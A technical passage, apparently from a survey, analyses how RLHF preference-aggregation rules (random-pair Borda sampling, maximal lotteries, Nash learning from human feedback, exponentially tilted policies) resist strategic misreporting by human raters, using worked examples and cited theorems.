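A language model can write endlessly many responses, so a developer cannot list them and draw two with equal chances. The base model can write both candidates instead. Let Borda(y) be the probability that a random rater prefers y to a response written by the base model, counting an identical response as half a win. The developer returns y if it is the first candidate and wins or the second candidate and wins. Each of these has probability π_base(y)·Borda(y), so

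π(y) = 2·π_base(y)·Borda(y).

Borda(y) cannot exceed 1, so a response's probability can at most double. A response that wins half its comparisons keeps the same probability, and the probability of one that loses them all falls to zero.

The factor of 2 is the same whatever the raters report. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so Borda scores always average 1/2 under the base model. The usual exponential tilt has no such fixed factor, so a false report that raises B's score also changes C's probability when the developer rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

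A developer can train this policy without a reward model by having the base model generate pairs of responses, asking a random rater to choose one from each pair, and training a new model on only the chosen responses. Something similar already happens with images. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) describe how the image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures, and the ones they choose to enlarge end up in a public training set. They prove that if a model is trained on the sample chosen from each set of K, and learns the distribution of chosen samples exactly, the probability of any output grows by a factor of less than K. In their model, users choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities rather than always picking their favourite.

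The standard pipeline also produces this policy if the reward is log Borda(y) and the tilt strength is 1. The exponential then cancels the logarithm and leaves π_base(y)·Borda(y), up to a constant factor of 2.

Doubling may be too little. Suppose the base model answers a prompt well 40% of the time, and every rater prefers any good answer to any bad one. With two candidates, the policy answers badly only if both are bad, so it answers well 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. With four candidates this rises to 87%, and with ten to over 99%. The rule remains strategyproof if the drawn rater picks their favourite of K candidates, because the raters' reports don't affect which candidates the base model writes. But the developer needs to know each rater's favourite of several responses, and a larger K brings the rule closer to random dictatorship.

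It then also usually fails to select a compromise. In the previous section's example, where 10 raters share a second choice S, drawing two of the 11 responses selects S 16% of the time. The raters' average expected utility is 0.23, compared with 0.1 under random dictatorship and 0.9 if the developer chose S.

### Repeating the process

A developer could instead keep two candidates and repeat the process, using each new model to write the next round's pairs. Ferbach and colleagues show that with a single reward function, the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs. With very many candidates per choice, t rounds have the same effect as standard RLHF with tilt strength t.

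The outcome is more varied if the developer draws a different rater or group for each choice. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) study two reward functions, where the first decides each choice with probability q and the second decides the rest. They assume that the two favour separate regions of outputs, that each choice has very many candidates, and that training never reinforces outputs outside these regions. The model then settles on a mixture of the two regions, and the first region's share gets closer to q the less each reward function reinforces the other's region. If each reinforces the other's region at most a tenth as much as its own, an even draw gives each region a share between 44% and 56%. Repeated draws therefore produce something like a random dictatorship of the two groups.

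It is not strategyproof along the way, however, because the answers in one round affect which pairs appear in the next. Suppose the base model gives A, B and C equal probability and the developer trains for two rounds. Rater 1 reports BAC in the first round and answers honestly in the second:

| | A | B | C | Rater 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest in both rounds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.633 |
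| After the false first round | 25.9% | 40.7% | 33.3% | 0.626 |
| After the honest second round | 26.6% | 41.7% | 31.7% | 0.641 |

The lie makes the first round's outcome slightly worse for Rater 1. But B then appears more often in the second round's pairs, and since most raters prefer B to C, C wins less often. Overall, Rater 1 does better by lying.

### How little the best response gets

If the list of m responses is fixed, each response appears in m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the developer draws it with probability 2/m. Even a response that every rater ranks first therefore wins with a probability of only 2/m. If all raters rank nine responses the same way, the best response wins 22% of the time, the second best 19%, and the four worst a combined 17%.

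Brandt and colleagues calculated how several strategyproof rules perform in the worst case. The table applies their formulas to nine responses and a large pool of raters, and for comparison includes a draw in which every response is equally likely. A response is dominated if every rater prefers the same other response to it.

| Rule | Lowest chance for a Condorcet winner | Highest chance for a dominated response |
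|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 0% |
| Equal draw among all responses | 11% | 11% |
| Random-pair rule (Borda) | Just over 11% | 19% |
| Randomized Copeland rule | 22% | 19% |
| Coin toss between random dictatorship and randomized Copeland | 11% | 10% |

A Condorcet winner that wins every contest by a bare majority is only slightly more likely to be chosen under the random-pair rule than if every response had an equal chance. The coin toss in the last row gives it about the same chance as the random-pair rule does, but halves the chance of choosing a dominated response.

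With at least three raters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. For supporting-size rules, the limit follows from counting pairs, as above. For point-voting rules, Brandt and colleagues use reports in which each of about half the options could become the Condorcet winner if raters reordered only the other options. This reordering doesn't change the option's own place in any ranking, so a point-voting rule gives it the same probability before and after. Each of these options must therefore already have at least the guaranteed probability, and their probabilities can sum to at most 1. The randomized Copeland rule is the only strategyproof rule that reaches 2/m and treats all raters and all options alike.

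Brandt and colleagues show that a developer who tolerates a small chance of a dominated response can move only slightly away from random dictatorship. With m ≥ 3 options, a strategyproof rule that never gives a dominated option a probability above (1 − ε)/m is a mixture in which random dictatorship has a weight of at least ε. With nine responses, keeping each dominated response's probability below 1% requires a rule that is at least 91% random dictatorship. A strategyproof rule with no random dictatorship in it sometimes gives a dominated response a probability of at least 1/m, which is what the equal draw gives it.

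Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asked how closely a strategyproof lottery can approximate an ordinary voting rule. He measured this by the expected score of the selected option as a fraction of the highest score. The random-pair rule always achieves slightly more than half of the highest Borda score. With nine responses, the guaranteed fraction is 56% by his formula, compared with 50% for choosing each response with equal probability. As the number of options grows, the best fraction that any strategyproof rule can guarantee approaches one half.

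The proof constructs rankings in which one good option is hard to identify. Each of m − 1 raters places this option at random among their top √m, and the raters list the other options in rotating order, which gives those options mediocre totals. A rule that uses only one ranking cannot identify which of the top √m options is the good one, and a rule limited to two options probably leaves it out. By the mixture theorem, every strategyproof rule is a mixture of these two kinds of rule. The best possible fraction also approaches one half for the Copeland score, but it shrinks like 1/√m for the number of first places. Procaccia concedes that these results hardly give a positive answer to the title's question, but argues that the proportional rules are still more reasonable than an equal draw. For example, the randomized Copeland rule never selects an option that loses every majority contest.

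Raising the scores to a power before turning them into probabilities favours the highest-scoring options. In the running example, cubing the Borda scores lets Rater 1 raise their expected utility from 0.633 to 0.663 by reporting BAC. Brandt and Lederer prove that a large class of such rules is still weakly strategyproof. With a high enough power, these rules come as close as the developer likes to always choosing the option with the highest score. Procaccia's bounds rule this out for strategyproof rules.

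These limits are less severe for a language model than they look. A guarantee of 2/m is useless when m is enormous, but it has to hold equally for every response, including nonsense. A developer who draws candidates from the base model no longer treats all responses equally. The rule then at worst leaves a good response near its original probability, though the raters still add only a modest improvement.

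### Near-duplicates

An earlier section added C′, a paraphrase of C that all three raters rank just below C. If the developer draws two of the four responses with equal chances, A has a 22% chance of winning, B has 28%, and C and C′ together have 50%. Rater 1's expected utility falls from 0.633 to 0.472, although no one has changed their mind about A, B or C. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only concerns what raters report about a given set of responses. If Rater 1 could instead add a paraphrase of A that everyone ranked just below A, their expected utility would rise from 0.633 to 0.70.

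Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of them neither helps nor harms any other option, and the remaining clone wins if the removed one would have won. Instant-runoff voting and two other well-known rules have this property. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that with four or more options, all three can fail for near-clones, however small the fraction of voters who rank another option between the two. In votes from Scottish local elections, group deliberations and figure skating, the closer two options were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner.

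Drawing candidates from the base model solves part of the problem. Suppose the model used to give answer C a third of the time and now words it in two ways, each a sixth of the time. A and B are compared with some version of C as often as before, so their probabilities stay the same. The result depends on how often the base model gives an answer, not on how many wordings it uses. But that frequency reflects the model's earlier training, and the raters don't control it.

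Reward models are also sensitive to the choice of candidates. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that unless Bradley–Terry fits the raters' preferences perfectly, the best reward model depends on how the developer samples the pairs. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art overtook them after the researchers added near-duplicates.

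Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate, measuring distance between numerical representations of the texts. Near-duplicates then split one weight between them, and in the Paris experiment the average rewards hardly changed. A developer could also draw each candidate with probability equal to its weight. The random-pair rule would remain strategyproof, because the weights don't depend on anyone's preferences. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, the result then depends on how the developer measures similarity.

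### When an answer about one pair affects another

The random-pair rule is strategyproof because an answer about A and B affects only the choice between A and B. But a reward model uses each answer to predict preferences about other pairs.

Suppose a model predicts preferences from length alone. On one prompt, Rater 1 values the short answer A at 1 and the long answer B at 0.9. On another, they value a long answer at 0.9 and a short one at 0. If Rater 1 is the only rater and answers honestly, the model learns that the longer answer wins half the time. If it then chooses the longer answer half the time, Rater 1's expected utility is 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.45 on the second, an average of 0.70. If Rater 1 falsely reports preferring B to A, the model always chooses the longer answer, and the average rises to 0.90. Rater 1 loses 0.05 on a prompt they hardly care about and gains 0.45 on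 one that matters to them. If they supply only a third of the data, they gain a third as much, about 0.07. In a large pool, the gain from lying is tiny, but the penalty it replaces was also tiny.

Rater 1 gains because they care about something the model's features cannot represent. If they cared only about length, they could not prefer the short answer on one prompt and the long one on the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training can leave raters no reason to lie, but their result assumes that the model's features represent everything raters care about. Reward models built from language models usually learn their features during training, so the raters' answers also influence which features the model has.

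Generalisation can even override unanimous answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can happen in reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Training finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. A model whose weights fit most comparisons may still score y′ above y when every rater prefers y. If a developer drew y and y′ and let this model choose, it would choose y′ more than half the time, whereas any rater drawn would choose y.

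The exact guarantee therefore requires raters to compare the candidates directly. This is feasible for a fixed set of prompts with a few prepared responses each, such as different ways a model might decline a particular kind of request. For everything else, the developer has to rely on predictions, which raters can try to influence.

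## Maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback

In the example from earlier sections, ten raters have ten different favourites and the same second choice, S. Random dictatorship never selects S, and the random-pair rule selects it 16% of the time. A maximal lottery always selects it, because S beats each favourite by nine votes to one. This ability to find a compromise helps explain why researchers so often propose maximal lotteries for alignment. Germain Kreweras proposed the rule in 1965, Peter Fishburn studied it in depth in 1984, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes how others have since rediscovered it.

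### A game between two lotteries

The rule needs only the results of pairwise comparisons, and the developer doesn't have to know who gave which answer. The majority margin between two responses is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second:

M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y).

In the running example, two raters outvote one in every contest, so each margin is 1/3 in one direction or the other:

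| Margin of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Maximal lotteries can be defined by a two-player game. Each player chooses a lottery, one response is drawn from each, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the other player's. A lottery is maximal if its expected payoff is at least zero against every lottery the opponent could choose. What one player wins the other loses, and both have the same options, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. Linear programming can find one quickly. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that there is exactly one when the number of raters is odd and their rankings have no ties.

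To solve the running example, it is enough to check a lottery with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C against each single response:

- Against A, the payoff is (p_C − p_B)/3, so p_C must be at least p_B.
- Against B, it is (p_A − p_C)/3, so p_A must be at least p_C.
- Against C, it is (p_B − p_A)/3, so p_B must be at least p_A.

All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each response gets 1/3 and Rater 1's expected utility is 0.633. In any cycle of three responses, the same equations give each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1.

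Maximal lotteries also cope well with the paraphrase C′, which all three raters rank just below C. C′ gets no probability and the other three responses keep 1/3 each, whereas adding C′ made C the Borda winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that this protection is complete only for exact copies. Near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are.

A new response of a different kind can also help an existing one. If A and B are the only options, A wins by two votes to one and B's probability is 0. Adding C raises it to 1/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) calls a rule regular if a new option never raises the probability of an old one. Maximal lotteries are not regular.

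### Training a policy by self-play

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces it with a preference model. This model takes two responses and predicts what share of raters would prefer the first. The developer then looks for the policy π with the best win rate against its strongest opponent π′:

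max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The solution to Nash learning from human feedback is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a fixed list of responses, and no penalty for diverging from the base model. For open-ended text, developers approximate it by self-play. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and each response gets a reward equal to its win rate against the others. Training makes responses with higher win rates more likely, so the responses in the next round face different opponents.

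Suppose the policy in the running example currently produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. C wins 57% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 43%, so training makes C more common. B then gains because it beats C. Simple self-play can keep circling the equal mixture without converging to it. Developers usually add a penalty for distance from the base model, as in standard training, and Halpern and colleagues note that the game then has exactly one equilibrium.

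Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved the link between NLHF and maximal lotteries and tested it on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which they prompted for a favourite colour. They simulated a population of raters and generated 2,048 comparisons, drawing two colours and one rater for each. They trained one copy of Gemma with a reward model and standard reinforcement learning, and another by self-play.

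| Simulated raters | Standard training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | Always one colour, green in the reported run | Each colour about 33% of the time |

The second row has the same pattern of rankings as an earlier example in which the Condorcet winner, here blue, loses the Borda count. Adding green reversed the outcome of standard training, even though every rater ranked red and blue in the same order as before. In the third row, the three colours should have equal scores, but chance differences in the data or the training gave one a slight lead, and training with a strong tilt then made the model certain to choose that colour.

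These results confirm that self-play can reach the maximal lottery when there are three one-word answers and plenty of data on each pair. They provide little evidence about long responses, where the preference model has to generalise. All the simulated raters were honest, so the experiment did not test manipulation.

### How much welfare comparisons can secure

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give a different argument for NLHF, based on raters' average utility. They assume that each rater assigns each response y their own utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(η·(u(y) − u(y′))). η, which they call β, measures how reliably raters pick the response they value more. A rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time at η = 1 and more than 99% at η = 5.

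Distortion here is the worst-case ratio between the highest possible average utility and the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited comparisons. For maximal lotteries it is

D(η) = (η/2)·(1 + exp(−η))/(1 − exp(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each rater answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee less when there are many responses. For the Borda winner, which standard training selects when nothing holds it near the base model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most D(η)² and, for large η, at least about η.

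| η | Maximal lottery, and best possible | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out a short version of the proof for maximal lotteries. A rater who values y at u and y′ at v contributes 2σ(η(u − v)) − 1 to the margin of y over y′ on average. This function is steepest at zero, with slope η/2, and flattens towards s = (1 − exp(−η))/(1 + exp(−η)), its value when u − v is 1. It follows that

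2σ(η(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (η/2)·u − s·v.

Let W be the average utility of the maximal lottery and W* that of the best possible lottery. The maximal lottery's expected margin against the best possible lottery is at least zero, so averaging the inequality over raters and responses gives 0 ≤ (η/2)·W − s·W*. Therefore W*/W is at most η/(2s), which equals D(η).

An example with η = 10 shows why no method does better. Suppose 4.8% of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group chooses A almost every time, and the second rejects it only slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits evenly. A's average value is five times that of any other response, but the data don't distinguish A from the others.

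The penalty for leaving the base model widens the gap between the two methods. NLHF keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the same distance of the base model, because that policy is one of the opponents it must do well against. For standard training, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. Suppose most comparisons involve a response C that the base model almost never writes. The fitted scores then depend mainly on how A and B each do against C, and the worse of the two may score higher. If it does, the policy favors it, because the penalty prevents a switch to C. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when the comparison pairs come from the base model itself.

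The guarantee depends on noise in the raters' answers. An occasional "wrong" answer shows that a rater doesn't care much. Raters who never make such mistakes, like those in the running example, correspond to an infinite η, for which the bound is also infinite. (If preferences reflect distances, maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3, the same as random dictatorship, according to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026).) The guarantee also assumes that raters answer honestly.

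### The effect of one false ranking

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) recommends maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents and states that the use of probability "avoids some strategic manipulation". But the manipulation in the running example still works. With three raters and three responses, the maximal lottery is the same as the first section's rule, which chooses each response with equal probability when there is no Condorcet winner. Reporting BAC therefore again raises Rater 1's expected utility from 0.633 to 0.9.

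With only three raters, one report can reverse a majority. In a larger pool it usually can't, but it can still change the lottery's probabilities. For example, with 300 raters, 100 for each of the three rankings, the majorities form the same cycle and each response again has probability 1/3. If one rater with the ranking ABC reports BAC, A's lead over B shrinks from 100 votes to 98. C's probability is proportional to that lead, so it falls from 33.3% to 32.9%, while A and B each rise to 33.6%. With the running example's utilities, the rater gains about 0.004 in expected utility.

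The change is small, but the lie benefits the rater whatever their utilities are, because it moves probability from their worst response to both of the others. Maximal lotteries are therefore not even weakly strategyproof. The lie also raises A's probability by moving A down in a ranking, so the rule isn't monotonic either.

In NLHF, the penalty for distance from the base model weakens the effect of misreporting. At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to π_base(y)·exp(β·w(y)), where w(y) is its win rate against the policy itself. With three raters and a base model that gives all three responses equal probability, honest reports still lead to 1/3 each for any β, and Rater 1's expected utility is 0.633. If Rater 1 reports BAC instead, the policy produces B 73% of the time at β = 10 and Rater 1's expected utility rises to 0.76. At β = 1, the same report lowers it to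 0.632.

### When there is always a Condorcet winner

These manipulations all involve a cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner both before and after a rater changes their report, the rater cannot gain. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives a short proof. Suppose A wins when everyone is honest, and a rater who prefers B to A lies to try to make B win. The majority who prefer A to B doesn't include this rater, so it remains after the lie, and B cannot be the Condorcet winner. A similar argument shows that groups cannot gain by lying together.

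Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, show that this exception is nearly the only one. They assume an odd number of raters, at least three options, reports that always produce a Condorcet winner, and a rule under which every option can win with certainty for some reports. Under these conditions, a lottery rule is strategyproof exactly when it is a mixture of a random dictatorship and the rule that selects the Condorcet winner. For instance, a developer could toss a coin to choose between the two, or always select the Condorcet winner.

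Allowing even one further set of reports can destroy this freedom and leave only random dictatorships. For three raters and three options, the set of reports that Brandt and colleagues use to show this is the running example, ABC, BCA and CAB. (With an even number of raters, a similar theorem holds if the developer breaks tied contests with a fixed ranking.)

The condition is more demanding than it looks because it applies to false reports as well as honest ones. Suppose the true rankings are ABC, CBA and BAC, which make B the Condorcet winner. If Rater 1 reports ACB instead, C beats B, B beats A, and A beats C, a cycle that the true rankings don't produce. The maximal lottery then picks each of the three with equal probability. If Rater 1 values A at 1, B at 0.2 and C at 0, the false report raises their expected utility from 0.2 to 0.4. To rule this out, a developer would have to restrict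 what raters can report, which a later section discusses.

### How common cycles are

*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) quotes William Gehrlein's formula for the probability that three options have a Condorcet winner, if every possible split of the raters among the six rankings is equally likely. The probability is 96% with three raters and 94% with very many. Real preferences aren't random in this way, and shared views usually make cycles rarer. Brandt and colleagues cite strong empirical evidence that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner.

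The evidence for language models is mixed. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, cite several studies that found preferences without a consistent order. But when they computed the maximal lottery for a set of models from votes on LMArena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the probability. These votes pool many prompts, and disagreements about particular answers may cancel out, so they don't show how often raters' preferences form a cycle among the responses to one prompt.

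Measuring that directly is difficult, because sparse data produce false cycles. When raters find three responses equally good and the developer collects one label per pair, a quarter of such triples will show a cycle by chance. A developer who relies on the Condorcet exception would therefore need several labels per pair on the prompts that matter, particularly on contested topics, where raters also have the strongest reason to lie. A language model can also write far more than three responses, and it becomes less likely that any response beats all the others as their number grows.

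### Comparing lotteries by the likelier winner

So far, raters have judged lotteries by expected utility. They could instead use pairwise comparison, preferring the lottery that is more likely to return the better response when they draw once from each. Rater 1 then no longer gains by lying in the running example. The equal draw gives Rater 1 something better than B a third of the time and something worse a third of the time, so Rater 1 is indifferent between the equal draw and getting B for certain.

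Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, asked which rules are strategyproof for such raters. Maximal lotteries are not, even with three options. Their example has five raters:

| | Reports | Probability of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Two ABC, two BCA, one CAB | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| One BCA rater reports CAB | Two ABC, one BCA, two CAB | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 |

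The lie shifts probability from A, the rater's least preferred response, to C, their second choice. If we draw one response from each lottery, the rater prefers the one drawn after the lie with probability 13/25 and the one drawn under honest reporting with probability 5/25.

However, another rule works for three options. When no pairwise contest is tied, it is the rule from the first section, which selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks one of the three at random with equal probability. Richard Potthoff proposed it in 1970 for a similar purpose.

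But with at least four options and an odd number of raters that is at least five, no rule that always selects the Condorcet winner is strategyproof for these raters. The proof for five raters uses two sets of reports that differ only in one rater's ranking, neither with a Condorcet winner. A strategyproof rule would have to choose with equal probability among A, B and C for the first set, and among A, B and D for the second. In the first set, the rater whose ranking differs prefers D to C, so they would gain by reporting their ranking from the second set instead.

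A second theorem covers rules that treat all raters alike and all options alike, and that never return a lottery if another is, by pairwise comparison, at least as good for every rater and better for some. With at least four options and at least three raters, every such rule is manipulable, except possibly when there are exactly four or six raters.

Pairwise comparison is also a doubtful description of raters in RLHF because it ignores how much better one response is than another. Rater 1, for example, values B at 0.9 and would normally take it over a one-third chance of C. A policy answers the same kind of prompt many times, so the average value of its answers seems a better guide to what raters want.

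### Sensitivity to the mix of raters

The maximal lottery can also change abruptly when everyone is honest and only the makeup of the pool changes. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups of users, English speakers and Spanish speakers. In both groups, Model 1 beats Model 2 and Model 2 beats Model 3. Model 1 also beats Model 3 among English speakers but loses to it among Spanish speakers. Every margin is 0.6.

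If English speakers supply 55% of the comparisons, Model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If they supply 45%, the pooled majorities form a cycle. Models 1 and 3 then get 48% each, and Model 2 gets 5%. Someone who can change who answers, for instance by recruiting raters or opening accounts, could therefore change the result without anyone answering falsely.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries instead. The developer specifies a range of plausible margin matrices, such as one for each group and all their mixtures, and chooses the lottery with the best worst-case margin over that range. In the example, this lottery selects Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third. The lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model in either group, whereas Model 1 alone wins only 20% against Model 3 among Spanish speakers.

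Khalaf and colleagues split the LMArena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models instead of putting it all on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had a substantially higher win rate in its worst group.

Brodkey and colleagues address a related weakness of NLHF, whose welfare guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. They train one policy that takes a user's groups into account, and prove that it achieves the bound D(η) in every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to. Each group's result also depends on fewer raters, so a false report can have more influence on that result.

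Robust lotteries don't prevent lying either. They give probability 1 to any response that all groups rank first, and with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that do this are random dictatorships. If each rater is their own group, the robust lottery draws equally among the responses that are some rater's favourite, regardless of how many raters share each one. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 favour A and Rater 3 favours C. A and C each get probability one half, and Rater 1's expected utility is 0.5. If Rater 1 instead reports B as their favourite, A stays in the draw because Rater 2 favours it. A, B and C then each get probability one third, and Rater 1's expected utility rises to 0.633.

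## Soft policies that limit what a false report can gain

In the previous section, the penalty for moving away from the base model reduced what Rater 1 could gain by lying, and at a weak tilt it removed the gain. Standard training uses the same kind of penalty, which produces a policy that gives every response some probability and changes gradually as the rewards change, so a single report can shift it only by a limited amount. Such a policy is not strategyproof, but a developer may accept this if the most a rater can gain is negligible.

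### A limit on the gain

Suppose one rater's report can change the reward of any response by at most Δ. In π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)), the term for each response then changes by a factor of at most exp(βΔ). The sum of these terms, by which we divide to make the probabilities add up to 1, also changes by at most that factor. In the worst case a response's own term rises while the sum falls, so the policy π′ after the lie satisfies

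π′(y) ≤ exp(2βΔ)·π(y).

If the rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, averaging them under both policies gives U′ ≤ exp(2βΔ)·U, where U is the expected utility of an honest report and U′ that of the lie. Since U is at most 1,

U′ − U ≤ exp(2βΔ) − 1.

The policy is therefore ε-strategyproof with ε = exp(2βΔ) − 1, whatever the other raters report and whatever the base model is.

In the examples below, a response's reward is its Borda total divided by the number of raters. With three responses, each rater gives a response between 0 and 2 points, so Δ = 2/n. The table shows the most that a rater could gain:

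| Raters | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

"No useful limit" means that the formula gives more than 1, which no rater could gain. The formula's limits are higher than necessary, because a lie multiplies the odds of any group of responses by at most exp(2βΔ), which raises the group's probability by at most (exp(βΔ) − 1)/(exp(βΔ) + 1). When βΔ is small, this is about βΔ/2, a quarter of the figures in the table.

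The relevant number of raters is how many determine the rewards on a given prompt with their answers, so the first row can apply to a narrow subject even if the dataset has 100,000 raters.

### Rater 1 at different tilt strengths

With three raters the limit is too loose to be useful, so we calculate the gain directly. Honest reports give A, B and C a reward of 1 each. The base model gives all three responses equal probability, and an honest report is worth 0.633 to Rater 1. If Rater 1 reports BAC instead, the rewards become 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and 1 for C.

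| β | A, B, C after the lie | Rater 1's gain | The lie pays if the rater values B above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28%, 39%, 33% | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 23%, 45%, 32% | 0.0005 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 0.055 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.1%, 96%, 3% | 0.236 | 0.53 |

At a weak tilt, the lie mostly replaces A with B, which leaves Rater 1 slightly worse off. At a strong tilt, it also removes much of C, which Rater 1 considers worthless, so Rater 1 gains. The gain and loss cancel at a β of about 0.96. But no tilt strength makes the policy strategyproof, because a rater who values B almost as much as A loses almost nothing when B replaces A. Even at β = 0.1, a rater who values B above 0.99 gains by lying.

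In a larger pool the gain shrinks but need not disappear. Suppose 1,000 raters take part, β is 10, and the policy currently produces A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each. A rater with Rater 1's utilities who swaps A and B in their report raises their expected utility from 0.5050 to 0.5063, a gain of 0.0013, which is far below the limit of 0.04. The policy rarely produces A, the rater's favourite, so helping B against C matters more to them than helping A.

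### The exponential mechanism

This way of limiting manipulation comes from research on privacy. A randomized procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most exp(κ). (The usual symbol for κ is ε, which here already stands for a rater's gain.) When κ is small, someone who sees the output learns almost nothing about any one person's data.

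McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that a person with little effect on the outcome also has little reason to lie. Their exponential mechanism gives each option a score q and selects it with probability proportional to exp(κ·q/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one person can change any score. If we set β = κ/(2Δ), the mechanism is the RLHF policy for a base model that gives all options equal probability. Zhang, Shi and colleagues extended the privacy guarantee to any base model in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) and obtained the same factor of exp(2βΔ). They aimed to protect raters' labels from disclosure without adding noise to training, but the protection against lying follows from the same inequality.

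*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) gives a bound on how much accuracy the exponential mechanism loses. In the notation used here, the selected option's score falls short of the best score by at most ln(m/p)/β with probability 1 − p. With three responses and p = 5%, the shortfall is at most 4.1/β. To keep it below 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 2, a developer needs a β of about 41. A rater can then gain at most 0.18 from a false report in a pool of 1,000 raters, and at most 0.002 in a pool of 100,000, so only the larger pool combines a nearly optimal response with a negligible reason to lie.

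A language model can write endlessly many responses, so the number of options m isn't a useful measure. The same argument works with 1/π_base(y*) in place of m, where y* is the best response. If the base model writes y* once in a million attempts, the developer needs a tilt about four times as strong as in the example with three responses. The required tilt grows only with the logarithm of 1/π_base(y*).

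When a result is close, differential privacy limits how strongly a rule can favor the winner. Suppose a rule makes a Condorcet winner at least α times as likely as any other option. If A is the Condorcet winner but beats B by a single vote, and one changed report would make B the Condorcet winner, that change must lower the odds of A against B from at least α to at most 1/α. Under a differentially private rule, one changed report can change these odds by a factor of at most exp(2κ), so α cannot exceed exp(κ). At κ = 0.01, a Condorcet winner that wins by one vote can be only 1% more likely than its rival. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) describes a rule that reaches this limit. In *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that three families of noisy Condorcet rules, including one based on the exponential mechanism, are approximately strategyproof.

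Differential privacy also covers repeated use, but with a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that if users see T answers from the policy, κ grows to T·κ. This matters for privacy, since many answers reveal more about the data than one, but not for a rater who cares about the average value of the answers, because the limit on the gain applies to each answer separately. The limit is much weaker for a rater who wants a certain claim to appear at least once in a million answers, because that goal depends on all the answers together.

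### No reason to lie and no reason to be honest

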